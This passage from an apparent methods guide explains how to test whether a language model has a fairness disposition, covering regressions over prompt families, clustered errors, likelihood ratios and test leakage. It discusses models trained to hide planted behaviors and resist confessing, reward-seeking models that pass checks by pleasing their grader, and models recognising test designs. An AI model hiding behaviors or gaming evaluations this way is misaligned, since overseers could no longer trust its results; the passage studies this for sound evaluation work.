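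The auditor's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted and hidden the behavior. On average across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest kind of model, trained on documents describing the behavior, and in 22.2% of investigations of the hardest, trained on demonstrations and then penalized for confessing. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped somewhat with the easiest models but made results slightly worse on those with the stronger training against confession. A fairness evaluator has an easier job than these auditors because the rival explanations are already written down. But a test that works on one kind of reference model may still fail on another.

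This matters even more for tests of internal causes. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how well the quirk could be read from internal activity still varied widely with the training method. Quirks mixed into a model's normal post-training were often harder to read than quirks added afterwards. Developers don't add fairness to a released model as a separate last step, so testing a method on models trained that way may overstate how well it will work on released models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests also checking whether a reference model's internal activity and written reasoning still look natural after training.

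### Step three: estimate each effect separately

The regressions that Ritov and colleagues fitted to the animal data are a good pattern, with prompt families in place of species and studies. A prompt family is one story with all its rewordings and conditions, so the neighbors with the lamp oil would be one family. If p is the probability of a rejection, the regression is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁B + b₂I + b₃C + b₄J + b₅IC + b₆IJ + u + vI.

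Each capital letter is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it isn't. B stands for the better payoff in view, I for inequality (the other player gets the 80), C for the charge and J for the judge. B is 1 whenever I is 1, so b₂ measures the effect of inequality beyond that of seeing a larger sum. The random effects u and v differ between families. A higher u means more rejections in general, and a higher v means a stronger response to inequality.

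The effect of inequality is b₂ with no charge and no reviewer, b₂ + b₅ with the charge, and b₂ + b₆ with the reviewer. A fairness disposition should make b₂ and b₂ + b₅ clearly positive and leave b₁ and b₆ near zero. A reaction to the larger sum would appear in b₁, and reward-seeking would appear in b₆. If the model were following a cue, v would vary widely across families, because only some of them contain the cue.

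Suppose the estimates are a = −2, b₂ = 0.2 and b₆ = 2.5, with the other coefficients at zero. In a typical family with no reviewer, inequality raises the rejection rate from 12% to 14%. With a reviewer, it raises the rate from 12% to 67%. An evaluator who pooled the two settings would report that inequality adds about 29 percentage points, although nearly all of that increase comes from the setting with a reviewer.

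The family terms are there because 100 answers to one prompt are not 100 subjects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers may be independent draws from one model's output, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Imagine a model that rejects half of all offers on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between families. If the evaluator uses F families and collects n answers from each, the variance of the measured rejection rate is

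0.04/F + 0.21/(Fn).

The 0.04 is the variance between families, and the 0.21 is the average variance of single answers within a family. With 100 answers from one family, the standard error is about 21 percentage points. With five answers from each of 20 families, it is about 6. Treating the 100 answers as independent would give about 5 in both cases. The 100 answers from one family give about the same precision as one answer from each of six families, and collecting thousands more from that family would barely reduce the error.

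Running every family in every condition removes a family's general tendency to produce rejections from the comparison, leaving only differences in its response to inequality.

Errors of this size occur in practice. In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as the usual errors indicated. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) found that treating similar prompts as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

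The main sources of variation depend on the task. In Messing's safety data, prompt wording explained less than 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of model that scored the answers explained 43.8%. But in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, formatting alone had large effects. A small pilot can show where to spend the budget. Lin treats 20 independent clusters as a rough minimum for this kind of regression, which here means at least 20 families. An evaluator who tests fewer than five models should describe the differences between them rather than generalize to all language models.

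In repeated games, each choice affects later ones, so uncertainty should be calculated by resampling whole pairs of players, as Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) did in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They also looked at individual games and found that, without communication, 91.5% of the Qwen agents changed their action every round. An average cooperation rate near 50% would have hidden this.

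### Step four: combine the evidence

A control's likelihood ratio is the share of fair models that pass it divided by the share of rival models that pass it. Both shares should come from the reference models. This example uses invented numbers:

| Control | Fair models that pass | Cue-following models that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised game | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Players start with unequal money | 90% | 30% | 3 |
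| Unfamiliar cases | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |

Suppose the evaluator considers fairness and cue-following equally likely before the test, so the odds are 1 to 1, and an unknown model then passes all three controls. If the controls are independent, the odds of fairness become 4 × 3 × 2.5 = 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.

But the disguised game and the unequal-money test may share a weakness. If both state the important facts in short, tidy sentences, some cue-following models might treat any such prompt as a fairness problem. Suppose 75% of the cue-following models that pass the disguised game also pass the unequal-money test, while fair models still pass it 90% of the time. Passing the second test then has a ratio of only 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. The odds that the model is fair fall to 4 × 1.2 × 2.5 = 12 to 1, and the probability of cue-following rises from about 3% to 8%. To detect such overlaps, the evaluator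 has to record which combinations of controls each reference model passes.

One failure doesn't necessarily settle whether the model has a fairness disposition either. If the model passed the first two controls but failed on unfamiliar cases, the likelihood ratio for that failure would be 25/70, or about 0.36. The odds that it has the disposition would then be 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%.

The 92% estimate also leaves out reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that thinks its grader likes fairness would pass these three controls about as often as a fair one. If the evaluator starts with equal probabilities for fairness, cue-following and reward-seeking, the probability of fairness after the three passes is 48%. More tests of wording could never raise it above 50%. Raising it further requires a control that separates fair models from reward-seeking ones, such as training copies of the model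 on opposite beliefs about what its grader wants.

The inputs are uncertain too. If the 20% for the disguised game comes from 4 passes among 20 cue-following reference models, its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%, and the likelihood ratio could be from about 2 to 14. Testing each reference model on more prompts would not narrow these ranges much, because the evaluator is estimating how often such models pass and has only 20 of them. The starting odds are also a judgment. A skeptic who starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of fairness would end at 3 to 1 instead of 12 to 1. Reporting the likelihood ratios lets readers apply their own starting odds.

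### When a fair model fails

A fair model may accept 20 points against the other player's 80 because rejecting would destroy all 100 points, and it may object to that waste more than to the unequal division. The evaluator can check this by also letting the model move points between the players, for a small deduction of points, so that it can correct the division without destroying all 100 points.

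The model may also reject the premise, for instance by saying that it has no use for points. Having the model decide on behalf of a user avoids this problem, but loyalty to the user may then affect the choice. Or the model may refuse to answer. Højmark and colleagues discarded refusals, which makes sense when measuring coding style. In a fairness test, however, a refusal may be a reaction to the unfairness. If a model rejects 50 of 100 unequal splits, accepts 20 and refuses to answer 30 times, leaving out the refusals gives a rejection rate of 71%. The evaluator should also report the range from 50%, which counts every refusal as an acceptance, to 80%, which counts every refusal as a rejection.

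A model that gives more to whoever needs more will fail a test that counts only equal shares as fair. The calibration should include a reference model trained to divide by need, and the evaluator should rewrite any scoring rule that labels that model unfair. The test could also state that both players are equally well off, so that dividing by need and dividing equally give the same split.

The wording of a question can also hide an ability. Lin describes a study in which GPT-4 failed a test about social blunders when researchers asked whether the speaker had known a certain fact, but passed when they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or had not. GPT-4 had apparently avoided committing to an answer without certainty. LLaMA2-70B passed the standard version but attributed ignorance to speakers even in stories that implied they knew. The standard version alone would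 have underrated GPT-4 and overrated LLaMA2-70B. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) also cites evidence that incidental demands of a task can mask what a model can do. If fair reference models often fail a control, the evaluator should simplify it before using it on other models.

### Wording the conclusion

Ye and colleagues argue that claims should be no stronger than the robustness checks behind them, and that results that will guide policy need the strictest checks. The rows below apply this to fairness. Each row assumes that the model has also passed the controls in the rows above it.

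| Controls the model has passed | What the evaluator can write |
|---|---|
| Standard dictator game only | "The model split $100 evenly in 94% of its answers to this prompt." |
| Changes in wording and in relevant facts | "Across 30 stories, its choices followed who would end up with what, and changed little with names, units or format." |
| A cost, and no mention of a judge | "This also held when fairness cost the model points and when the prompt mentioned no judge." |
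| Unfamiliar cases, and copies with opposite beliefs about the grader | "In the kinds of case tested, the results favor a disposition to divide fairly over cue-following and reward-seeking." |
| Removal of internal features under a neutral prompt | "Removing these features made the divisions less fair, so they contribute to the model's choices." |

If the prompt mentioned no judge, the evaluator should report that, and not the stronger claim that the model believed nobody was judging it. If the evaluation finds no effect of inequality, the evaluator should report that result along with the effect sizes it makes unlikely, such as those above 15 points. The evaluator should not conclude that the model does not care about fairness, because the test does not show that.

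Every conclusion should also name the model version, the system prompt and the dates of testing. Lin cites substantial changes in GPT-4's performance on several tasks between its March and June 2023 versions. A company that wants a model to divide real pay needs results on cases about pay, from the model version and system prompt it will use.

### Published tests and training data

A published test can end up in the training data of later models, along with the expected answers and the reasoning behind each control. A model trained on the example of the recipient who already has $40 could answer 30 from memory. A model's success can also depend on small details of a test. In one example from Lin, GPT-4's accuracy on a variant of a familiar false-belief puzzle fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it.

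Keeping the items private is the most direct remedy, but it has two drawbacks. Testing a model through its developer's servers sends the developer the prompts, so privacy depends on an agreement about how the developer will use them. Outsiders also can't check the items, though the evaluator can let a second group inspect them and can publish each set after retiring it.

Another remedy is to have a program generate new variants with different goods, amounts and stories. This takes little effort, but the model being tested may learn the template behind them, and a language model that writes the variants may add habitual phrases that become new cues. The variants also have to measure the same thing. Messing's framework, for example, requires them to keep the same task and answer format. Testing the variants on the reference models would show whether they still separate the rivals.

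Testing a new model on both published items and new private ones can reveal that the published items leaked into its training data. If the model chooses fairly in 95% of published cases and 70% of equally difficult private ones, only the 70% is good evidence. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the template that both sets share. Some private items should have an unfamiliar structure as well as an unfamiliar story. For example, a game could let the proposer keep a quarter of its share after a rejection. Evaluators should also repeat the calibration for each new model, because reference models built from an old model may be a poor guide to it.

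None of these remedies stops a model from recognizing the general design, as some models did when Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt. More models may recognize such designs as more of them become public. Fresh numbers won't prevent this, so some of the divisions should be minor steps in long, ordinary tasks.

If a model that has read the published controls also divides things fairly in ordinary tasks with unfamiliar structures, it may have learned the principle from the test, so leakage is less of a worry.
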